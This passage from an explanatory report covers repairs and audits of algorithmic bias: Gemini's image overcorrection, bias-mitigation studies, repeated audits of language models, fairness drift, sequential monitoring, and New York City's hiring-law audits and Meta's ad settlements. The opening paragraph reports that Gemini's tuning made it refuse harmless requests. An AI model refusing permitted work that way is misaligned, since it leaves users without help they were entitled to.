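Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the next day that the tuning hadn't allowed for requests that clearly shouldn't show a range of people. He said the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, so it refused harmless requests. Google brought back pictures of people in August 2024 with a new image model, at first only for paying users.

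Google didn't publish exactly what it had changed. Margaret Mitchell suggested that the system might have been adding ethnic terms to users' requests without showing them. A rule like that works for "a doctor", because the user hasn't said what the doctor looks like and a range of doctors is a fair answer. The same rule produces historically false images when the request is for "a German soldier in 1943".

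Gemini's repair would have passed a test made up only of requests such as "a doctor" and "a CEO". That test would have left out requests where the user or the facts already determined who should appear. The letting agency's first repair failed for a similar reason. The engineer had removed the gap between names with a rule that then disadvantaged pensioners.

Language models can overcorrect too. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) tested three instructions meant to make their recommendations fairer to different users. The instructions improved fairness by up to 74%, but in some cases the models over-adjusted after inferring a user's gender from a pronoun.

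### When a repair for one group affects another

Several recent studies test whether reducing bias on one attribute, such as gender, increases it on others. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried four repair methods on ten small models, each time targeting race, religion, gender or profession, and then measured bias on all four attributes. The repairs significantly improved the score on the targeted attribute in 20.6% of cases and significantly worsened the score on another attribute in 31.5% of the checks.

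Those numbers sound damning, but the score mixes bias with the ability to write sense:

score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

S is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. Coherence is the percentage on which it prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one. Suppose a model starts with a coherence of 90 and an S of 60, which gives a score of 72. A repair that lowers S to 55 but also lowers coherence to 78 reduces the score to 70.2, even though the model has become less biased.

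Some of the 31.5% is therefore damage to the model's language rather than bias that moved from one group to another. Small test sets also add noise. The religion test had only 78 items, so one changed answer moves S by 1.3 points. The methods also often failed to reduce the bias they targeted. An internal change to one layer reduced stereotyping on its own target in only 35% of runs, compared with 72.5% for BiasEdit, which edits the model's weights. The method that did worst is related to the one Karvonen and Marks used, which is a reason for caution about their results. They adjusted every layer of much larger models, which may explain why their results were better.

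Paraschou and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on gender questions from the BBQ benchmark, then tested them on other attributes such as age, disability and religion. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous. One describes parents choosing between a male and a female teacher and asks who is good at the job. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half include the facts needed to answer.

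Overall, the gender training helped with every attribute in all three models. But all three got significantly worse on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, and Llama 3.1 also got worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and disability.

An average can easily hide a decline on one type of question. Suppose a model gets 450 of 500 ambiguous questions right and 350 of 500 clear ones, or 80% overall. After training, it gets 420 and 450 right. Its overall accuracy rises to 87%, but it guesses about people's character in 30 more cases where it should decline to answer.

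Some of the improvement also came from learning the answer format rather than from becoming less biased. One of the models, Mistral 7B, often failed to answer in the required format before the training. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from learning about fairness, because they trained and tested on the same benchmark. The decline on physical appearance is harder to dismiss, because it occurred in three models from different companies and went against the general trend.

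Repairing a bias against one group can help other groups rather than harm them. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which tested repairs to medical AI assistants using chest X-rays, points out that this can happen when the attributes are correlated. If an assistant is less accurate for older patients and the women in the data are older than the men, a repair for age will also narrow the gap between women and men. To isolate the effect of a repair, the researchers compared age groups within the same race and gender. In these comparisons, each repair did most for the attribute it targeted.

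Operators can also address several attributes at once. *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness* does this with a single combined target, and its repaired model drew CEOs who varied more in gender, race and age. The obvious next check, which Gemini failed, is whether the model follows requests that already specify who should appear.

### Which repairs spread

A repair tends to affect as many cases as the cause it removes. When the health algorithm's developer and outside researchers tried a new prediction target, the excess illness among Black patients fell across a national dataset, because the old target had affected every patient's score. Google's block on the word "gorilla" could affect only that word. When Facebook removed some advertisers' targeting options, it left in place its own system for choosing who sees an advertisement.

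Retraining on broader data is probably the best choice for a system that works badly for some group on one well-defined task. The face-analysis companies got large improvements this way, and CelebSET suggests that such accuracy can hold for new faces. That evidence doesn't justify assuming that other tasks improve too.

Instructions to a language model are a reasonable stopgap, but an operator should trust them only in the conditions it has tested. Most testers would not have thought to include a sentence from a careers page in their tests. If the operator has access to the model's internals, changing them looks more dependable for decisions such as hiring, at least for the attributes the change targets. The evidence comes from few models and attributes, and the poor results with small models are a reason for caution.

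The operator can measure how far any repair reaches before releasing it. If a hiring assistant favoured candidates with English names, for example, the operator should test the repaired version on names that played no part in the repair, then add the real job advertisement and the limit on interviews. It should also replace the names with other clues to a candidate's background, such as a college or a dialect, and check for bias by age and disability. A few tests should include cases where the detail matters, such as a job that requires fluent Polish, to check that the assistant hasn't learned to ignore a qualification because it hints at where someone comes from.

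## How long repairs and audit results last

A hiring assistant that passes every test before release can still treat applicants unequally a year later. Its supplier may have replaced the model, different people may be applying, or the employer may now be using it for another kind of job. Each change can affect repairs and audit results differently.

| What changes | Effect on a repair | Effect on an audit result |
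| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Retraining can erase a repair inside the model, while a filter outside it usually survives | The result describes a model that people no longer use |
| The people and data | A gap that the repair had closed can reopen | The measured gap goes out of date, although the model is the same |
| The use | An instruction that worked for one task can fail in another | The result stays true of the old use but may not apply to the new one |

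Repairs outside the model can last a long time. Google's block on the word "gorilla" was still working eight years after the complaint.

### The same audit a year later

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit three times over 13 months to see whether its results would hold. In a simulated venture investment, language models read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their names and universities. Each name suggested a gender and one of six origins. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half had attended less prestigious universities in the same three countries. Each model saw each of the 216 profiles 25 times per run.

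The first audit, on September 14, 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. Facchini repeated it exactly a year later with the companies' newer models and one from Anthropic, and again in October 2026 with six pitches instead of one. The three rounds took 248,400 calls in total. By the second round, only one of the original four models was still available by the same route:

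| Model in the first audit | What had happened a year later |
| --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on May 31, 2026 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on June 1, 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Together AI, the company hosting it, withdrew it from the access route Facchini had used |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI still offered it under the same name, but its results had changed |

GPT-4.1 received identical prompts in 2025 and 2026. It gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. Facchini mainly reports Cohen's d, which divides a gap by the spread of the amounts. On that measure the premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37, about four fifths of its original size. Five weeks later it was 0.38, so the drop wasn't just variation between runs. A premium for founders with French names over those with white American names fell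 from 0.30 to zero.

The nine effects that Facchini measured in GPT-4.1, taken together, changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). The evidence that the elite premium itself fell is weaker. The fall is statistically significant if every call counts as a separate observation, but the calls used only 36 names, and the fall was no longer significant when Facchini treated the names as the sample.

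### Does a bias belong to a whole class of models?

The elite premium appeared in all 16 model runs with the original pitch. In the October round, which tested six models on six pitches, it appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The premium's size varied much more, with d ranging from 0.17 to 0.88 across the 16 runs.

Facchini concludes that the bias is common to this class of models, probably because companies train them on similar data, but that audit results apply only to the version tested. The second conclusion has better support. All four newer models differed from their predecessors in their overall pattern of effects, and DeepSeek's results show how misleading an old audit could be. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its successor funded elite founders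 33 points more often but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. An audit of only the amounts given to funded founders would show a big improvement, but the average gap across all founders, including those who got nothing, grew from €31,421 to €75,055.

Results can also change within weeks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from a d of 0.71 in September to 0.88 in October, though its name stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved over the same period, but it had varied by almost as much within a single run, so the drop may be noise. How long a finding lasts therefore depends partly on how precise it is. After 13 months, the models still favoured graduates of elite universities, but GPT-4.1 no longer gave them €17,000 more.

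One simulated setting isn't enough evidence that biases belong to a class of models. Facchini deliberately chose a bias that was large and present across models, so finding it in every model is weak evidence about biases in general. Some investors would also defend this preference, since education isn't a protected trait. And Facchini worked out the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data. The premium for female founders is more useful evidence, because gender is a protected trait. It was positive in all 16 runs and clearly positive in 35 of the 36 later combinations. But the French premium vanished from one model in a year, so some biases don't persist even in a single model.

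A counterexample comes from medicine, where an earlier study had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients' pain differently depending on their race and gender. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave the same written cases, plus six new ones, to 17 newer models in 24 configurations. None of 1,386 comparisons between patients of different races and sexes was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Every difference in estimated pain severity was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results are less reassuring, because in one of the two studies the researchers couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. They also used a different prompt format from the earlier study. Even so, it would probably be wrong to still cite the GPT-3 result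 as a fact about language models.

Other biases have come back in later models, as *When LLMs Imagine People* found with OpenAI's models. In that audit of invented people, the average bias score was 0.95 for GPT-5 but 0.71 for the smallest GPT-5 model, so even models released together can differ widely. An operator that replaces a model should assume that a known bias remains, possibly at a different size, until a test shows otherwise.

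### How much warning suppliers give

Facchini also examined the documentation and contracts of the five model providers and Together AI. Their stated notice periods for retiring a standard model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months for such models, but each gave only three months' notice for the model in the study. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same, and the notice periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time.

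Auditors can't look up the date of some changes. According to its documentation, OpenAI reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year, which can change the output of the same model. Facchini calls this version drift and distinguishes it from product drift, in which a different model takes over. Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since October 8, 2026. It announced this in a changelog, but someone who looked only at the model's answers wouldn't know.

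A company that runs an open model on its own computers avoids most of this, because it decides when the model changes. Retraining the model can still undo the company's own repairs.

### Repairs lost in retraining

Companies often fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of their own task. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that language models kept only part of an earlier reduction in bias after being fine-tuned on new data. Freezing the repaired part of the model during fine-tuning, to protect the repair, reduced bias in one test but increased it in two others, possibly because it left the model less capacity to learn the new task.

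Whether a model is repaired before or after fine-tuning can affect how long the repair lasts. In *GRADIEND* (2025), GPT-2 lost the benefit of a gender-bias repair when it was fine-tuned afterwards. Repairing the model after fine-tuning avoids this, and in seven of ten cases it did not harm performance on the task. Repairing it before fine-tuning takes less work, since one repaired model can serve many tasks. The order made little difference for most of the other models tested, partly because fine-tuning on that particular task reduced their bias anyway.

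Fine-tuning doesn't usually reduce bias. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *RobustDebias*, report that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social biases in BERT models, and they propose repairing models during fine-tuning instead of beforehand. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) concludes that repairs before fine-tuning do little to prevent harm in the final task, and that most of the bias in that task comes from the fine-tuning data.

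The original biases can outlast the repairs. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that a model's biases tend to survive fine-tuning, even on data that doesn't contain them. But in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) corrected inherited biases with fairly minor changes to the fine-tuning data, often with little loss of performance.

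Much of this evidence comes from small, older models, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones. Even so, a company that fine-tunes a repaired model on its own records should check those records for bias first and retest the model afterwards, since both steps take little effort.

### When the people change

A gap can also appear without any change to the model. Suppose a hiring program advances 80% of applicants who have a driving licence and 40% of those who don't, regardless of sex. In the first year, half of the men and half of the women have a licence, so the program advances 60% of each. The employer then starts recruiting in another city, where 75% of male applicants and 25% of female applicants have a licence. Among these applicants, the program advances 70% of men and 50% of women, so the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.71.

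Medical researchers call it fairness drift when a model's performance changes differently for different groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for it in data on 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. Using data from 2013, they trained models to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models followed the design of a risk calculator that surgeons use. The researchers then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, as if hospitals had been using them throughout.

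The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients over the decade, but the decline was larger for Black patients. All three models had started out more accurate for women than for men, and those gaps widened.

Davis and colleagues also tried updating the models whenever predicted risks stopped matching actual outcomes for the patient population as a whole. The updates reduced the accuracy gap between women and men to near its original size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the mortality model and had no detectable effect on it in the pneumonia model. The updates improved the pneumonia model's accuracy for both Black and white patients, but the accuracy gap between them remained.

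Operators need to monitor more than the gap between groups. The pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men but stayed about as reliable for women, which narrowed the gap on this measure. Updating the model improved its predictions, but more for men, so the gap widened again. An auditor who looked only at the gap might have advised against the update.

Davis and colleagues tested many trends without fully correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the smaller patterns may be due to chance. But the study is good evidence that routine maintenance aimed at the whole population won't reliably keep a model fair.

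### When the use changes

A repair can stop working as soon as a system is put to a new use. The anti-bias instructions that Karvonen and Marks tested failed in more realistic prompts, even though the model and the applicants were the same.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models with Japanese prompts, employers and résumés. The models favoured women, as models had in earlier Western studies. The prompt included a common repair, an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender, but it didn't remove the bias.

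Technical settings are also part of the use that an audit covers. Young and Matthews found that the share of answers recommending a high opioid dose for the same reference patient ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings, although some of this variation could come from differences in hosting and prompt format. An operator that switches off a model's reasoning to save money should therefore test the new configuration before relying on old audit results.

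### Why daily checks raise false alarms

Because audit results can expire in many ways, an operator may want to test for bias every day. Vadlamani and colleagues describe this task as monitoring whether a system is violating a constraint when the evidence is uncertain. The operator sets the constraint, for example that selection rates for men and women may differ by at most five percentage points. It can't observe the true rates, only a stream of individual decisions, so it has to keep estimating the risk of a violation and step in when that risk gets too high.

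Ordinary significance tests are a bad fit for this. Suppose a hiring program is perfectly fair, and each day the operator tests that day's applicants at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n days:

| Days of checking | Chance of at least one false alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 90 | 99% |

Over a year the operator can expect about 18 false alarms. If it instead runs each day's test on all applicants so far, the results overlap, so false alarms are rarer. The chance of at least one still exceeds a quarter after 30 checks, and it keeps growing as the operator continues testing.

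The operator could make each test stricter than the one before, for example by halving the significance level each time, from 2.5% for the first test to 1.25% for the second and so on. This keeps the total risk of a false positive below 5%, but by the tenth test the level is 0.005%, and the operator would detect only very large gaps.

### A test that can run every day

Sequential tests solve this problem by letting the operator check the results as often as it likes. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, explain their test with an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the system is unfair. If the system is fair, her bets don't make money on average, so a large profit is evidence of bias.

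Here is a simple version for the hiring program. The gambler looks at one man and one woman at a time and bets a fifth of her money that the program favours men. If only the man advances, her money grows by 20%. If only the woman advances, it shrinks by 20%. If both or neither advance, it stays the same. In symbols:

new money = old money × (1 + λ(m − w))

Here λ is the stake, 0.2 in this example, and m and w are 1 if the man or woman advances and 0 otherwise.

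The operator raises the alarm if the gambler ever reaches $20. If the program is fair, a mathematical result called Ville's inequality guarantees that her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long she plays. The operator's total risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, instead of 5% per day.

If only the man advanced in 34 pairs and only the woman advanced in 14, the gambler has about $21.60, which is above the $20 that sets off the alarm. If the true selection rates are 50% for men and 40% for women, she needs about 300 pairs on average to reach $20, although an unlucky run can take far longer. If the rates are 60% and 40%, she needs about 100 pairs.

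With a fixed stake, the gambler slowly goes broke while the program is fair, because every win followed by a loss leaves her with 96% of what she had. After 300 such pairs she would typically have about five cents left, and she would take much longer to notice a bias that began then. The method of Chugg and colleagues starts with a stake of zero and uses earlier results to adjust the stake and choose which group to bet on. They proved that it still detects a lasting gap that opens later, with a delay that grows at the same rate as if the test had started when the gap opened. It can also ignore gaps smaller than a chosen size, such as five points.

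Repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data raised far too many false alarms without a correction. With the halving correction, they usually took longer than the betting method to detect a real gap.

The guarantee covers false alarms, but the method can still miss a gap that opens and then closes. It also requires data on the outcome it tests. Selection rates are available immediately, and a hospital knows within 30 days whether a patient has returned. An employer may never find out how well the people it rejected would have done the job, so it can't monitor wrongful rejections this way.

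### When to audit again

Nobody has established how often an operator should check a system. The US standards institute NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. In the resulting study, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, list the best frequency as an open question and report a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods. The main options do have different strengths, however:

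| Schedule | What it is good at finding | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual audit | Slow changes, in the model or the people | Anything that starts soon after the audit, for most of a year |
| Audit after a model change | New patterns of bias in a replacement model | Unannounced changes, and changes in who uses the system |
| Regression tests on every release | The return of a known failure, before users meet it | New failures, and changes in who uses the system |
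| Sequential monitoring of real decisions | A lasting gap between groups that the operator tracks | Brief gaps, small groups and untracked traits |

An annual audit alone is too infrequent for a rented language model. New York City's hiring law lets operators rely on an audit for a year for the tools it covers. An operator that relied on a September 2025 audit of Gemini 2.0 Flash for that long would have spent the last three and a half months using a different model.

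Auditing after each model change works better, but the operator has to know when the model has changed. Facchini recommends using a fixed version where the supplier offers one, recording which model answered each request, and auditing again after a retirement notice or redirect. These steps wouldn't have caught the shift in Claude Fable 5.1, because the recorded model name stayed the same. For a rented model, it therefore makes sense to run the regression tests on a schedule, perhaps weekly, as well as before every release of the operator's own software.

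Simulated tests are quick enough for this, since Claude's October run of 5,400 calls took little more than an hour. Before blaming the supplier for a new result, the operator should run the same test twice on the same day to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Young and Matthews call this variation the noise floor. They cite a study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of cases when researchers repeated the same prompt. If changing a patient's race also changed about 9% of that agent's actions, that would not be evidence of bias.

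The operator also has to decide what to do when an alarm is real. For medical tools, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists whether and when a change in fairness warrants a pause as an open question for researchers and policymakers. Switching off a program that offers patients extra care also takes that care away from the people it was selecting correctly. A hiring program is easier to pause, because the employer can have people read the applications while it looks for the cause.

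## Whether laws and settlements produce real repairs

Regular testing costs money, and the people harmed can rarely prove that a company skipped it. Lawmakers and courts have therefore tried to make companies look for bias. Some rules only require a company to run a test and publish the numbers, while others require it to change how its system treats people.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, was the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). It covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool ten business days before using it, according to *Automated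 Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* by the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law.

If a tool selects applicants, the auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor reports what share of each group scored above the full sample's median. The law doesn't require figures for age or disability.

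Scoring above the median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.3 can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. City of New York (2025) lists as a limitation that companies don't have to act when an audit finds bias.

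Employers also judge for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with a résumé and a cover letter can conclude that it doesn't need an audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* criticises the law for leaving this decision to companies.

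As a result, nobody can tell from an employer's website whether it is breaking the law. In *Null Compliance*, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits posted by 18. The other 373 might have ignored the law, used no automated tools, or decided that their tools didn't count. The paper calls this "null compliance".

### What employers published

In a larger 2025 study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. There was no central register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations.

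Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Evasion explains at most part of this gap, because some of that software doesn't rank or select anyone and some of those companies may not hire in New York. Even so, a 2% posting rate is very low for a law meant to inform job seekers across the city.

Among the audits that employers did publish, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. The 53% figure is some evidence that employers don't publish only flattering results. But the law didn't require these employers to find out why their ratios were low.

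Missing data makes the better-looking ratios hard to trust. In 83% of audits, some applicants hadn't stated their race or sex, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom the tool selected, and *x* applicants are missing the relevant information, then

s / (a + x) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

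The lower limit is calculated by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 500 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 500 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 450 out of 1,500, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 500 were women and the tool selected them, the women's rate would be 63%.

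When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, and they acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they instead divided the missing applicants among groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both results show that a published ratio of 0.9 can be compatible with a large disparity, though neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

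The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers and several kinds of job. Pooling hid gaps in individual positions at the hiring vendor pymetrics. Under New York's rules, an employer can post an audit with little or no data about its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits posted by different companies. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that probably drew on the same analyses, which may be legal because the law allows pooling.

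An auditor may use test data when there is too little real data. About 16% of the reports used it, and for another 9% Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the type of data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores come out about equal for every group if the sample is large enough, whatever the hiring tool does to real people. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

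An impact ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did. Most of these ratios seem to have come from disagreement about which groups could serve as the comparison. Auditors are allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants were often missing.

Companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

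### Two complaints in two years

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In June 2025, the commissioner of DCWP told the City Council that her agency had no special expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said the agency hadn't received many complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

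In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement ineffective. DCWP had received two complaints in that period. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by making 12 calls to 311, the city's general helpline, and only three were routed correctly. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* uses the audit to warn businesses that they can't count on lax enforcement.

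Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law. The agency had never investigated why complaints were so rare.

Better routing of complaints would help, but only partly. DCWP invites people to report employers that fail to have a tool audited, post a summary of the audit or give notice, but an applicant who never received a notice may not know that a tool was involved. If the applicant does know, and the employer has posted its audit, the law gives DCWP no power to act on the audit's results.

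DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the employers had posted the results. Nobody fully investigated them, so they remain potential violations. DCWP had a workbook for assessing cases and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither in its own review.

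The 32 companies were also the easy cases, since they had all published something. An employer that published nothing because it wrongly decided the law didn't cover it would not have been in the sample.

### What the city has changed since

In its reply to the Comptroller, DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking and closer reviews of audits, with interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But it refused to study why complaints are rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. It said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources.

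DCWP's resources have since grown. A new mayor appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the agency. In May 2026, Levine testified that it had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, its highest number ever (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). He listed many recent cases, including some over delivery workers' pay, junk fees and used cars, but mentioned none under Local Law 144.

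By autumn he had turned to AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports a speech in which he set out a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's warning to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), described a new research and analytics division at DCWP and advised companies to list the hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but it does not change private employers' duties.

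The city now has more capacity to enforce the law and a commissioner who seems inclined to use it, but it is less clear whether employers have to do anything different. As late as August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026) wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that enforcement could tighten quickly if DCWP followed the Comptroller's recommendations. Even perfect enforcement would only ensure that employers commission and publish audits.

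### Facebook's first repairs

Facebook's advertising system went through a longer series of repairs, and after each one outsiders found that part of the problem remained. In October 2016 ProPublica reported that advertisers could keep Black, Hispanic and Asian American users from seeing a housing advertisement. Facebook called these categories "ethnic affinities" and assigned them based on what users did on the site.

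Facebook promised to stop advertisers from using the categories for housing, jobs and credit, and in early 2017 it announced software to catch discriminatory advertisements. That November, ProPublica tried to buy dozens of rental advertisements that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved all of them, so it evidently hadn't tested the software by submitting similar advertisements itself.

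In 2018 Facebook removed more than 5,000 targeting options. In March 2019 it settled lawsuits by civil rights groups and agreed to a separate system for housing, job and credit advertisements, in which advertisers can't target by age, gender or postcode.

This did repair the tool that advertisers used to choose an audience. But advertisers only define who may see an ad. Facebook then chooses who in that audience sees it, partly by predicting who will respond.

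In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested this second step by buying advertisements and giving them all the same target audience. The researchers had not asked for the ads to be shown more to any race or gender, but the audience for lumber jobs was 72% white and 90% male. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver jobs was 75% Black.

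The researchers also made images almost fully transparent, so that people saw a blank picture but software could still read the original. Delivery was skewed much as it was with the visible images. Users' reactions to the pictures therefore couldn't explain the skew, and Facebook's software must have been sorting the advertisements by their content.

A difference in qualifications could explain why men see more advertisements for lumber work. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) controlled for this by comparing advertisements for jobs that need similar qualifications at companies with different workforces. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where most are women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advertisement. The same test found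 no such skew on LinkedIn, so the skew isn't an unavoidable result of targeted advertising.

The 2019 settlement also led Facebook to replace Lookalike Audiences, a tool that takes a list of an advertiser's customers and finds similar users. The replacement, Special Ad Audiences, ignored age, gender and postcode. Researchers gave both tools the same skewed lists and reported in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* that the new audiences were skewed by gender and age nearly as much as the old ones. People's clicks and page likes are related to their gender and age, so deleting the explicit fields changed little. Word vectors had kept their gender bias after a repair for much the same reason.

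### A settlement with numbers in it

In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act and about half a minute of its 2021 revenue. The other terms, which mattered much more, required Meta to withdraw its Special Ad Audiences tool and change how it delivers housing ads, with a court supervising the agreement.

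The new method is called the Variance Reduction System. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares them with everyone who was eligible to see it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but only 35% of the views so far, it adjusts Meta's bids so that the ad is shown to women more often. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so the system estimates the audience's overall racial makeup from surnames and postcodes.

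In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets. By the end of that year, the difference between the actual and the eligible audience had to be at most 10% for most housing advertisements:

| | Share of advertisements that must be within 10% | Share that may exceed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 81.0% | 19.0% |

If women made up half of an advertisement's eligible audience, the advertisement would meet the limit with 42% of its views from women but not with 38%. The consulting firm Guidehouse had to verify Meta's results as an outside reviewer.

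The Meta settlement is much stricter than Local Law 144. It requires measuring what users experience, sets a numerical target and has an outsider check the results. In a 2025 study, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana and colleagues ran real advertisements and found that the system reduced the skew, as intended.

They also found that advertisers paid more for each person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. The targets allow this because they limit the difference between groups without requiring that anyone see more advertisements. Suppose an advertisement for a flat reached 7,000 men and 3,000 women before the repair, from an audience that was half women. If it now reaches 3,000 of each, Meta meets the target, but no more women see the advertisement than before. The real losses were much smaller than in this example. Imana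 and colleagues designed an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so fairness didn't require the extra expense.

The settlement also counts views instead of people. Showing one woman an advertisement five times improves the figures as much as showing it to five women. A company that has to meet a target will work on whatever the target measures, so the choice of measure is the most important part of such an agreement.

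### Beyond housing and beyond the United States

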